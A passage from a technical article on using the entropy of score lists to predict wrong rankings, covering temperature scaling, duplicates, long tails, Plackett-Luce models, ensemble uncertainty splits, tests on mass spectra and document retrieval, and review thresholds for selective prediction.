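The left side is the uncertainty implied by the scores, and the right side measures how poorly the probabilities matched the labels. Zendel and colleagues conjecture that low entropy should accompany good results because neural networks learn by minimising cross-entropy. But cross-entropy depends on the labels and candidate entropy does not, so a model can have very low entropy on a list it has ranked wrongly. Fitting the temperature makes the two equal only on average. If the 73% came from 95% success on one kind of question and 51% on another, the fitted temperature would still be about 2 and every list would have an entropy of 0.58 nats, which is too high for the first kind and too low for the second.

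Many users fix the temperature at a single value. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Difficulty-Gated Fusion of Reasoning Views for Temporal Retrieval*, calculate the entropy of the top 100 search scores after multiplying each by 20. They call the 20 a temperature, but in the terms used here the temperature is 1/20, or 0.05. A document that scores 0.1 below the best one then gets 14% of the best one's weight. They apply their method to six search models. If one model spreads its scores twice as widely as another, the same multiplier makes its lists look more certain for that reason alone. Holdcroft and colleagues combine entropy with score gaps and other features of the list.

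### What adding a constant does

Adding the same constant c to every score does not change the probabilities, because the factor exp(c / T) cancels in the softmax. The arbitrary constants in reward models' scores therefore do not affect candidate entropy. Multiplying all the scores by a number changes the entropy, because it is equivalent to dividing the temperature by that number.

Because constants cancel, a user can also adjust the temperature without seeing the raw scores. Mattei and Loureiro point out that the logarithms of the softmax probabilities differ from the raw scores only by a constant, so both give the same result at every temperature. This works only if the probabilities come from a softmax over the list. If a service converts each score separately to a number between 0 and 1, the gaps between scores change, and the user would have to reverse the conversion first.

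### Near-duplicates

Suppose the chatbot drafts answer A twice, with one comma moved, and both copies score 2.0. The entropy of the sky list rises from 1.03 to 1.32 nats and the effective number from 2.8 to 3.7, although the user has no new option. An identity from information theory separates the real choice from the spurious one. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, use it to analyse the reasoning text of language models, and it holds for any division of a list into groups:

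H = entropy between groups + sum of (probability of group × entropy within group)

If we treat the two copies of A as one group, the entropy splits into 1.32 = 0.84 + 0.69 × 0.69. The last term comes from the meaningless choice between the copies. The remaining 0.84 is still lower than the original 1.03, because the second copy raised the combined probability of A from 0.53 to 0.69. A duplicate is not evidence that an answer is better, so it makes more sense to remove duplicates before the softmax, which restores the entropy to 1.03.

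Papamichalis and Ruane use a constructed example to show how misleading total entropy can be. They compare a model's next-word probabilities at two points in a piece of reasoning. At the first point, the total entropy is 1.54 nats, nearly all of it from uncertainty about whether to write a connective such as "Wait" and which one to use. At the second, it is 1.45 nats, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the substance of the next step. Someone who chose the point with the higher total would pick the first, where the uncertainty about substance is only a sixteenth of that at the second.

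For answers that are similar but not identical, Srivastava mentions the Vendi Score, which calculates an effective number of answers from the similarities between them, so two nearly identical answers count as little more than one. The result depends on how the user measures similarity. A measure based on wording might treat "light scatters" and "light does not scatter" as near-duplicates.

### Several correct answers

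Entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, an excellent reward model might give all seven colours the same high score and a wrong answer such as brown a very low one. The entropy is then ln 7, or 1.95 nats, and the effective number is 7, even though any of the seven top-scoring answers is correct.

The order is equally harmless here. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, count the best possible rankings of n items of which m are relevant:

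number of best rankings = m! × (n − m)!

Here m! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m. Seven colours and one wrong answer give 5,040 error-free rankings. Fitting the temperature does not remove the problem. If each labeller picks one favourite colour, the fitted probabilities may match those picks, but the entropy will still be high because people's favourites differ.

### Long tails of poor candidates

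Search engines often score hundreds of documents for one query, most of them irrelevant. Suppose one good document scores 5 and all the others score 0, at a temperature of 1:

| Poor documents | Probability of the good one | Entropy | Effective number | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.53 | 12.5 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.40 | 602 | 0.93 |

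The gap between the good document and the rest is 5 in every row, so the model separates them equally well each time. Each poor document has very little probability, but a thousand of them together have 87%. Dividing the entropy by ln n does not correct for this, since the normalised entropy also rises, from 0.16 to 0.93.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that the softmax makes this unavoidable. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no candidate's probability can exceed

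exp(δ / T) / n

so every probability shrinks towards zero as the list grows. With δ = 5 and 1,001 documents, the limit is 0.148. They were studying the attention mechanism inside language models, which uses a softmax to select from a text, but the proof applies to any list of scores.

One remedy is to keep only the top k candidates, with the same k for every list. Srivastava proves that cutting off the weakest items always lowers the entropy based on squared probabilities, so values calculated with different cut-offs are not comparable. Keeping 20 of 100 equally likely items, for example, lowers the entropy by 2.3 bits (1.6 nats). Lowering the temperature also helps. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 raises the good document's probability in the longest list from 0.13 to 0.96. A temperature fitted to lists of four answers may therefore be much too high for lists of a thousand documents.

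The tail is sometimes useful, though. In Zendel and colleagues' tests, predictions from entropy improved as the calculation included more documents, up to about 400. Each comparison used lists of the same length, so no list could have higher entropy merely because its tail was longer. The tail could still show how far the best documents scored above most of the others.

### Lists with no good candidate

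Candidate entropy depends only on the gaps between the scores. A list with the scores −7, −9, −9.5 and −10 therefore has the same entropy, 0.73 nats, as a list with the scores 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. If low scores mean bad answers, even the top answer in the first list is bad, and a reviewer who skips lists with low entropy will miss it.

A user can also check the top score separately, but if the reward model has no fixed zero, they first need some ratings on a common scale.

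### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends the probabilities from the list as a whole to complete rankings. According to *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data* (2014), the model is named after Luce, who published a theory of individual choice in 1959, and Plackett, who derived the model for horse races in 1975. Developers of ranking systems now use it widely. *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) names two training methods based on it, ListNet and ListMLE.

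The model draws a ranking one item at a time. It picks the first item with the softmax probabilities, removes it, applies the softmax to the remaining items to pick the second, and continues until none are left. For the sky answers in the order A, B, C, D, the steps are as follows:

1. A comes first with a probability of 0.526.
2. B comes next, ahead of C and D, with a probability of 0.742.
3. C comes next, ahead of D, with a probability of 0.786.
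4. D takes the last place.

P(A, B, C, D) = 0.526 × 0.742 × 0.786 = 0.307

*Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) notes that the most probable ranking under this model is always the one sorted by score, and that an item's probability of coming first is its share of the total weight, which is its softmax probability. Here the ranking sorted by score has a probability of only 31%. Candidate entropy is therefore the entropy of first place under the Plackett-Luce model, and it leaves out uncertainty about which items come second, third or last.

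A computer can list all 24 possible orders of four answers, but not the roughly 10¹⁵⁸ orders of a hundred documents. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample rankings instead, by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and sorting. Each repetition gives one ranking with the correct Plackett-Luce probability. The noise is −ln(−ln u), where u is a new random number between 0 and 1 for each score. Counting how often each document lands in each place over a few thousand repetitions gives a good estimate of its rank probabilities. Some search engines also show users such random rankings to learn from their clicks.

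### Labels, ranks and whole orders

With the Plackett-Luce model, a user can calculate several entropies for the same list. The table gives them in nats for the sky answers. The label probabilities are the chances that each answer is good, which Platt scaling earlier gave as 0.82, 0.73, 0.37 and 0.11.

| Answer | Probability of first place | Term in the list's entropy | Entropy of the good-or-bad label | Entropy of the rank |
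|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The entropy of an item's yes-or-no label is highest when the item has a 50% chance of being good, and it does not depend on the other candidates, so it can differ greatly from the entropy of the list. If three answers tie for first place and each has a 99% chance of being good, the list's entropy is 1.10 nats, but each label's entropy is only 0.06 nats.

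The entropy of an item's rank measures how widely its possible positions are spread. Answer C has the highest entropy because it could plausibly take any of the four places, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.16, 0.54 and 0.20. D has the lowest because it comes last 77% of the time. Someone who only wants the right items in the top k needs another quantity, the probability that an item belongs in the top k.

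The entropy of the whole order is the sum of the uncertainties at each step:

1.03 (first place) + 0.67 (second, given the first) + 0.45 (third, given the first two) = 2.15

That corresponds to 8.6 equally likely orders out of 24. The order entropy is never lower than the candidate entropy, but it can be far higher. At a temperature of 0.1, the list with scores 1, 0, 0 and 0 has a candidate entropy of 0.0015 nats and an order entropy of 1.79, because the top candidate is almost certain and the other three are in random order. This difference matters when a user shows all four answers rather than only the top one.

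All these figures come from the same four scores and add no information about the model's mistakes. The Gumbel noise is equally large for every item, so the model treats the score of the rhymed answer C as exactly as reliable as A's. C's high rank entropy comes from its position in the list, and the same scores would produce the same entropy even if the training data had contained a million rhymes.

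### Gaussian score entropy

Some judges do produce a separate uncertainty for each score. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, study language models that compare two texts at a time and give a probability that the first is better. Their method looks for the scores that best fit all the comparisons, then puts a Gaussian distribution around them with a Laplace approximation. The entropy of that distribution is:

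H = n(1 + ln 2π) / 2 + ½ ln det(Σ)

Here n is the number of texts and Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each score and the covariance between the errors in each pair of scores. Its determinant, det(Σ), is small when only a narrow range of scores fits the comparisons well. If the errors are independent, each score with a standard deviation of σ contributes 1.42 + ln σ to the entropy. Unlike candidate entropy, the total entropy of the scores can be negative.

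The formula for Gaussian entropy does not include the best-fitting scores. Suppose two texts have independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that the texts are in the wrong order is 24% if the gap between their best-fitting scores is 0.1 and almost zero if it is 1, but the Gaussian entropy is −1.77 nats in both cases. Candidate entropy depends on the gap but not on the standard deviations.

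To combine the two, Fathullah and Gales also calculate the probability that a pair is in the wrong order:

P(wrong order) = Φ(−gap / standard deviation of the gap)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. This formula applies to only one pair, so they still use the entropy as a rough substitute to judge a whole ranking.

The Gaussian entropy also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score in a list of 16 texts adds 16 × ln 2, or 11.1 nats, without changing the order or the chance of an error. Comparisons don't determine the arbitrary constant in the scores, so the entropy would be infinite without further information. Fathullah and Gales prevent this when choosing comparisons one at a time by starting with a Gaussian of variance 1 for every score, but part of the entropy then depends on that starting Gaussian. They also warn that the judges are overconfident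 and that the Laplace approximation may fit badly.

### Why the list's entropy does not pick an item

A reviewer who finds a list with high entropy still has to decide which candidate to check. The candidate that contributes most to the total, the one with the largest −p ln p, is not necessarily the most doubtful. This term is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 1/e, or about 0.37. Candidates with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 contribute the same amount, about 0.35.

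The problem is clearest with two candidates that have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Only one can be the best, so both are equally uncertain, yet their entropy terms are 0.09 and 0.23. In the list with scores 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the second candidate also has the largest term, with an 11% chance of first place.

The grouping identity gives a better measure, if a check would reveal whether item i is the best in the list. Treating item i as one group and all the others as another, the average reduction in entropy is:

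−pᵢ ln pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)

This entropy peaks at a probability of 0.5. For the sky answers, it is 0.69 for A, 0.65 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.12 for D, so by this measure the reviewer should check A, although B has the largest term in the list's entropy. But the reviewer in the example records whether an answer is correct and suitable for a child, not whether it is the best of the four, and the entropy of the label the reviewer records is highest for C.

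## Ambiguity, ignorance and how well entropy predicts a wrong ranking

Two lists can have the same candidate entropy for different reasons. In one, the candidates may really be about equally good, while in the other the model has not learned to tell them apart. A single set of scores is not enough to distinguish these cases, but one can try to do so with several scorings of the same list, for example by the members of an ensemble.

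### Splitting the entropy of a list

The entropy decomposition for pairs of answers also works for whole lists. Suppose several scorers rank the same candidates, and scorer r gives candidate j the probability p(r, j). The split takes four steps:

1. Average each candidate's probability over the scorers, and call the result m(j).
2. Calculate the entropy of these averages, which is the total entropy.
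3. Calculate each scorer's own entropy and average the results. This is the aleatoric part.
4. Subtract the average from the total. Because m(j) is the average of the p(r, j), the remainder simplifies to:

mutual information = average over scorers of [sum over candidates of p(r, j) × ln(p(r, j) / m(j))]

total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

Mutual information is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. It is how much uncertainty about the best candidate would fall, on average, if we learned which scorer was right. It is zero only when all the scorers give the same probabilities, and with five scorers it cannot exceed ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

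Two scorers and two candidates are enough to show the extremes. If both scorers give each candidate a 50% chance, the total entropy is ln 2 (0.69 nats) and the mutual information is 0. If each scorer is certain of a different candidate, the total entropy is still ln 2, but all of it is mutual information.

Real lists fall between these extremes, and the temperature affects where they fall. Suppose a second copy of the reward model gives the sky answers the same scores as the first, except that the rhymed answer C gets 2.5 instead of 0.3. The first copy ranks A first, while the second ranks C first.

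| Temperature | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 91% |

Both rows use the same scores. At a temperature of 1, each copy spreads its probabilities widely, so the disagreement about C adds little uncertainty. At 0.1, each copy is almost certain of its own favourite, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the disagreement. A claim that most of a list's uncertainty is epistemic therefore means little unless it comes with the temperature and a reason for choosing it.

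### The split depends on the set of scorers

Mutual information measures how much a particular set of scorers disagrees. It measures the model's ignorance only if those scorers represent, in the right proportions, all the ranking functions that the training data leave plausible. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) raises this objection, calling mutual information a measure of divergence rather than ignorance.

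Scorers can agree because they all lack the same data. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a paper on recognising types of aircraft in images, describes ensembles in which every member favours common classes over rare ones. The mutual information is then close to zero for the classes with the fewest training examples. Likewise, if every copy of a reward model underrates rhymed answers, the mutual information will be close to zero even though answer C is scored too low.

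Training can also remove disagreement that should be there. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) considers a case in which the data cannot show whether a probability is low or high, say 0.1 or 0.9. An ensemble that faithfully represented this ignorance would have half its members at each value, giving a mutual information of 0.37 nats. But the single prediction with the lowest average loss is 0.5, so every member that trains successfully predicts 0.5, and the mutual information is 0. The paper finds the opposite problem in linear models whose predictions the data do not determine. The spread in predictions then comes from the random starting weights, and doubling the scale of those weights quadruples the variance.

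*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this kind of agreement in trained networks. The ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed on shifted data, where their errors grew.

The aleatoric part is no more reliable. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the average entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that the estimate can be highly inaccurate. For example, if five untrained copies of the model give every candidate roughly the same score, their average entropy is close to the maximum and their mutual information is close to zero. Almost all the uncertainty then looks aleatoric, although training would remove much of it.

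These objections concern what the two parts mean. A reviewer may only need a number that is high when the ranking is wrong, and it is easier to test whether a number meets that need.

### A test on mass spectra

The most direct test of candidate entropy comes from chemistry. A tandem mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses as a spectrum, which chemists use to identify the molecule. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) used a network that predicts a molecular fingerprint, a record of which of 4,096 features the molecule has. Each candidate molecule's score is the similarity between its own fingerprint and the predicted one.

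The test set had 17,556 spectra from 2,998 molecules, none of which appeared in training. Each spectrum came with up to 256 candidate molecules with the same chemical formula, always including the true one. An ensemble of five networks ranked the true molecule first for 13.1% of the spectra and in the top 20 for 47.6%. With so many errors, it would help a chemist to know which rankings to trust.

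To compare uncertainty signals, Jürgens and colleagues sorted the spectra from most to least certain and calculated the error rate among the most certain 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve. They then rescaled it:

relative area = (area − perfect area) / (random area − perfect area)

The relative area is 0 for a signal that puts every correct ranking ahead of every wrong one, and 1 for a random order. Suppose the model ranks two spectra correctly and two wrongly. In the perfect order, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2 as the chemist accepts more spectra, with an average of 0.208. If a wrong ranking comes second and a correct one third, the average rises to 0.333. A random order averages 0.500, so the relative area is (0.333 − 0.208) / (0.500 − 0.208), or about 0.43. This rescaling removes the effect of the model's overall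 accuracy.

The table gives the relative areas for three definitions of an error: the true molecule is not ranked first, not in the top 5, or not in the top 20.

| Signal | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy of the list | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.359 |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.407 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.438 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| Highest candidate probability | 0.366 | 0.406 | 0.498 |
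| Score gap between first and second | 0.439 | 0.576 | 0.696 |
| Rank variance of the top 1, 5 or 20 | 0.473 | 0.373 | 0.324 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.453 | 0.390 |
| Total entropy of the fingerprint | 0.917 | 0.927 | 0.911 |
| Distance from training data | 0.985 | 0.915 | 0.929 |

Total entropy did best for the top 1 and top 5. For the top 20, rank variance, which is the average variance of the leading candidates' ranks across the five networks, did better than total entropy, with a score of 0.324 (lower is better). A version calculated from only the top five candidates did slightly better, at 0.322.

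Mutual information was consistently weaker than total entropy, including when Jürgens and colleagues replaced the ensemble with dropout or a last-layer Laplace approximation. But adding the disagreement to the average entropy improved the relative area from 0.364 to 0.347 for the top 1 and from 0.407 to 0.359 for the top 20. Someone who has only one network and cares only about first place loses little by using its highest probability.

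Distance from the training data was nearly useless. For the top 1, its relative area was 0.985, almost the same as for a random order. Jürgens and colleagues explain that the network's internal representation is used to predict fingerprints and need not reflect how hard it is to find the right molecule. That difficulty also depends on the candidates, so an unfamiliar spectrum may be easy if it has only two, and a familiar one may be hard if it has 256 similar ones.

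They repeated the test with a transformer, another kind of network, which ranked the true molecule first for 17.4% of the spectra. This time the highest probability did best for the top 1, with 0.356 against 0.365 for total entropy. Total entropy did best for the top 5 (0.317) and the top 20 (0.320). Rank variance did worse for the top 20, with 0.409 using all 20 candidates and 0.347 using the top five. The leads in the first test, of entropy over the highest probability for the top 1 and of rank variance for the top 20, are therefore too small to rely on. Mutual information was weak with both networks.

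### How much of the signal is list length

The number of candidates, which can be counted without a model, predicted top-20 errors with a relative area of 0.390, better than the highest probability did. A longer list gives the model more chances to be wrong, and a list with 20 or fewer candidates cannot produce a top-20 error. Entropy also tends to rise with the length of the list, because its maximum for n candidates is ln n, so some of entropy's success could come from length alone.

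Jürgens and colleagues tried other ways of building the lists, which help to separate the two. In one version they removed the limit of 256 candidates, and about 59% of the lists then exceeded it, some with more than 20,000 molecules. In another they chose candidates by mass instead of formula, so nearly every list reached the limit. The table shows the relative areas for the top 20 with the first kind of network. (The first row differs slightly from the earlier results because its candidates come from a single database.)

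| Candidate lists | Total entropy | Rank variance | Highest probability | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same formula, up to 256 | 0.355 | 0.328 | 0.485 | 0.391 |
| Same formula, no limit | 0.269 | 0.228 | 0.427 | 0.254 |
| Similar mass, up to 256 | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.021 |

Counting the candidates beat total entropy without a limit, but was no better than a random order when the lists were nearly constant in length. Entropy still predicted errors there, but considerably less well, and its lead over the highest probability shrank from 0.130 to 0.077. Rank variance declined most. Its rank correlation with list length had been 0.78 in the main test, so much of its success for the top 20 came from differences in list length.

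List length mattered less for the top 1. In the unlimited lists, total entropy had a relative area of 0.303, against 0.469 for the number of candidates.

A chatbot that always drafts four answers is closest to the last row of the table, so its developers should expect entropy to predict wrong rankings less well than the main results suggest. Where the number of candidates varies, developers should use an ensemble to calculate uncertainty only if the resulting signal predicts wrong rankings better than a simple count of the candidates.

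### Matching the signal to the error

Much of this pattern follows from a general result. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that a user who accepts the most certain predictions and rejects the rest should sort all the predictions by expected loss, where the loss measures whatever the user counts as a mistake. The expected loss reflects total uncertainty, because a wrong answer is equally bad whether noise or ignorance caused it. Sorting by mutual information leaves out part of this loss.

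For a wrong candidate in first place, the expected loss is simple:

expected top-1 error = 1 − (highest average probability)

Entropy is the expected loss under a different rule, where the loss is −ln p and p is the probability given to the true candidate. If the probabilities were exactly right, the highest average probability would be the best possible signal of whether the top-ranked candidate is correct. Entropy did slightly better with the first network in the mass-spectra test, which suggests that this network's probabilities were not exactly right.

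For the top 20, the matching signal is the combined probability of every candidate outside the top 20. Two invented lists show how much the signals can differ. List X has two candidates with a probability of 0.5 each, and list Y has one with 0.6 and forty with 0.01 each.

| Quantity | List X | List Y | More uncertain list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected top-1 error | 0.50 | 0.40 | X |
| Expected top-20 error | 0 | 0.21 | Y |
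| 1 − highest probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | X |
| Entropy | 0.69 nats | 2.15 nats | Y |

The highest probability orders the lists correctly for first place but wrongly for the top 20, and entropy does the reverse. This explains why the highest probability fell so far behind entropy as Jürgens and colleagues widened the definition of success. The gap between the first two scores fell even further behind because it leaves out the rest of the list. Jürgens and colleagues did not test the combined probability of everything outside the top 20, which might have done better than either entropy or rank variance.

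The best temperature also depended on the error being predicted. It was close to the 0.003 used in training for the top 1, and higher for the top 5 and top 20. With enough labelled lists, a user can instead train a small model to combine several signals. Jürgens and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on a separate set of labelled spectra, using entropy, score gaps, list length and other features. The regression did slightly worse than the best single signal for the top 1 but reduced the relative area for the top 20 from 0.322 to 0.277.

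The results reversed under a more drastic change to the error measure. Jürgens and colleagues trained networks to predict individual fingerprint features and measured how closely the predicted probabilities resembled the true fingerprint. The total entropy of the fingerprint then did better than the highest candidate probability, with a relative area of 0.367 against 0.826. Most of this advantage vanished when they rounded the predicted probabilities to yes or no. Fingerprint entropy and the unrounded similarity measure both depend on how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1, which partly explains the advantage.

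Disagreement among an ensemble's members can be a particularly poor guide to errors when reviewers have little time. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 classifiers and sent the most uncertain 10% of cases to review. In all 40 settings, selecting cases by mutual information, which measures disagreement, caught fewer of the errors than selecting them by total entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Mutual information is high when the members' outputs vary widely, even if their average is far from the decision boundary and almost certainly right.

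Larger ensembles made this worse. In the setting with the most unequal scatter between cases, the loss grew from 13 points with 3 members to 57 with 50. Adding members measures the scatter more precisely but also averages out more of the noise that causes it, so the scatter is less related to whether the average is wrong. Bernardino and Aparicio simulated members with independent noise and tested no trained classifiers. Real members often share mistakes, so the figures may not apply to them, though disagreement would not reveal shared mistakes either.

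Mutual information is better suited to other purposes, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty for telling familiar photographs from pictures of house numbers. With an ensemble, mutual information was higher for the house-number picture in 87% of pairs, compared with 78% for a measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely label. The latter measure did best for choosing which examples to label for training.

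### Score spread in search engines

Search engineers were looking for signs of a bad ranking long before these tests, a problem they call query performance prediction. In 2023, Zendel and colleagues proposed using entropy for this and compared it with the standard deviation of the scores, using Robust04, a standard collection for document search. The two measures did about equally well with an older, word-based ranker, and entropy did somewhat better with a neural one. Their errors on individual queries had a correlation of only 0.5, so they often failed on different queries.

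Many developers use neither, and in applications where a language model answers from retrieved documents, they often discard any document whose similarity score is below a fixed threshold. Popular toolkits such as LangChain and LlamaIndex support this. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) used 11 retrieval models and 28 datasets to test whether the top score shows that a search has succeeded. They counted a search as successful if at least one relevant document was in the top 25.

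Their measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful search gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The table shows four of the results.

| Retrieval model and type of question | Top score | Gap between 1st and 25th score | Top score × standard deviation |
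|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor-Large, matching by meaning | 0.583 | 0.724 | 0.741 |
| Qwen, questions about time | 0.536 | 0.661 | 0.654 |
| ReasonIR, questions that need logic | 0.520 | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| BM25, matching by meaning | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The largest gain was 0.158, for Instructor-Large. On questions that need logic, the top score did not exceed 0.611 for any model. Holdcroft and colleagues explain that a document can closely resemble a question and still break one of its conditions, for example by describing the right event in the wrong year. Several such documents may score highly, and the top score then looks good even though the scores in the list are nearly equal. The keyword-based BM25 gained nothing on the simplest questions.

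All six signals they tested were top scores, gaps or measures of variance, and none was entropy. Entropy might share the advantage, since adding a constant to every score for a query changes the top score but not the gaps or the entropy, but the results do not show this directly. *Difficulty-Gated Fusion of Reasoning Views for Temporal Retrieval* uses entropy as one of eight features of a score list and reports that no feature predicts reliability on its own.

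Gaps did much better here than in the mass-spectra test, but the two results conflict less than they seem to because the tests used different gaps. Jürgens and colleagues measured the gap between first and second place, which matters for choosing one molecule. The gap in the search test extends to the 25th document, the same depth used to judge whether a search succeeded.

Holdcroft and colleagues also checked whether the signals improve final answers. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 1,384 questions using the top five documents from each retrieval model, and GPT-4o marked the answers. When the system answered every question, 63.5% of its answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 65.8% when it answered only the 10% of questions with the highest top scores, and to 74.1% when it answered only the 10% with the largest gaps.

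This average includes one extreme case, the retrieval model Qwen2, for which choosing by top score gave 39.1% correct answers and choosing by gap gave 76.8%. Without Qwen2, the average advantage of the gap falls from 8.3 points to 6.0. (The paper's text gives the number of retrieval models in this experiment as 11, but its detailed results list 14.) For BM25 and RaDeR, choosing by top score did better at this level of selection. With only about 138 answers per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

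Across all the questions, the gap only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct, with an average AUROC of 0.573 compared with 0.513 for the top score. The language model can answer correctly from its own knowledge after a failed search, or misread a relevant document after a successful one, and a signal based on the search scores cannot detect either case.

### Language models that judge their own rankings

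Some language models rank documents by reading them all and writing out an order, without giving scores. Users then cannot calculate candidate entropy, but they can ask for several rankings or ask the model how confident it is. *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two options using four models that each sorted 100 passages per query.

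For the first option, they compared the model's main ranking with 20 rankings sampled at random from its output. When they defined quality as the share of relevant passages in the top ten, they measured agreement by counting how many of the top ten passages two rankings had in common. When they defined it as nDCG@10, which gives more weight to higher places, they used an agreement measure that also gave more weight to higher places.

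The rank correlation between agreement and nDCG@10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.39 across models. For QPP-Gen, a leading method in which a language model judges each passage's relevance separately, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.37. QPP-Gen better predicted the share of relevant passages in the top ten with three of the four models. With the largest model, its correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.45 for agreement.

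One reason is that agreement can be low when nothing is wrong, just as entropy is high when any of the seven colours of the rainbow would be a correct answer. If 40 of the 100 passages are relevant, the model may put a different ten of them on top each time. Every ranking is then excellent, though the top tens hardly overlap. Agreement can also be high when the ranking is wrong, because the model repeats the same mistake in every sample.

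Asking the models for a confidence figure worked much worse. Most of the figures were above 0.8 whatever the quality of the ranking, and larger models were not clearly better. Guo and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its own nDCG. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.56 with actual quality, compared with 0.40 for QPP-Gen, but were further from the true values on average. A second version, trained to mark which of its top passages were relevant, had a correlation of 0.55 and much more accurate values. Both versions require new weights, so someone who has to keep an existing reranker would need to run it repeatedly instead.

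## Choosing which items go to review

A signal that predicts wrong rankings is useful only with a rule for which rankings to accept and which to check. Selective prediction means accepting a model's output only when its confidence passes a threshold and sending the rest, for example, to a person or a slower model.

### Coverage and risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system with two numbers. Coverage is the share of items that the user accepts without review, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted items. Suppose a user sorts ten requests from most to least certain, and the reward model's top answers turn out to be:

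right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong

| Requests accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the second gives the risk-coverage curve, whose area was used to evaluate the signals in the mass-spectra test. With a useless signal, the risk would stay near 30% at every coverage. The curve depends only on how the requests are ordered by confidence, so recalibrating every confidence with the same increasing function, as Platt scaling does, leaves the curve unchanged.

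Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, compared signals for deciding which queries to reject, using only the scores that 22 frozen document-ranking models gave to ten candidates per query. They rated each signal from 0 (as good as rejecting queries at random) to 100 (as good as knowing the labels). On average, the gap between the top two scores got 21.5, the top score 27.5 and the standard deviation of the scores 28.5. A linear regression that predicted ranking quality from the ten sorted scores got 37.4. For one model, the regression needed about 40 labelled queries on average to outperform the standard deviation. When they fitted it on one dataset and used it on the others, it did slightly worse than the standard deviation, at 27.8 against 30.4.

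### A threshold or a fixed budget

A user can review every item above an uncertainty threshold, or review the most uncertain items up to a fixed number. Suppose a platform handles 1,000 requests a day and its reviewers can check 100. On an ordinary day, 100 requests exceed the threshold, so both rules select the same ones. If rhymed explanations become popular and 400 requests exceed the threshold, the threshold rule gives reviewers four times as much work as they can do. The fixed-number rule gives them the 100 most uncertain requests and leaves the other 300 unreviewed. On a quiet day, the fixed-number rule also sends them requests that hardly need checking.

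The budget rule only requires uncertainties to be comparable within a batch, but the user has to wait until the batch is complete. A live chatbot has to decide on each request as it arrives, so it needs a threshold. For a 10% budget, the user can set the threshold at the uncertainty that 10% of past requests exceeded. In one of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, the share of queries rejected by thresholds set this way differed from the target by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average, but the new queries came from the same dataset as the old ones.

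### Thresholds with a guarantee

A user who wants at most 5% errors among the accepted items could label some past items and choose the loosest threshold that met this target. The chosen threshold would often be too loose, because some thresholds meet the target by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, uses an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate:

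1. Label m items and sort them by confidence.
2. Try the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the accepted items, n, and the errors among them, e.
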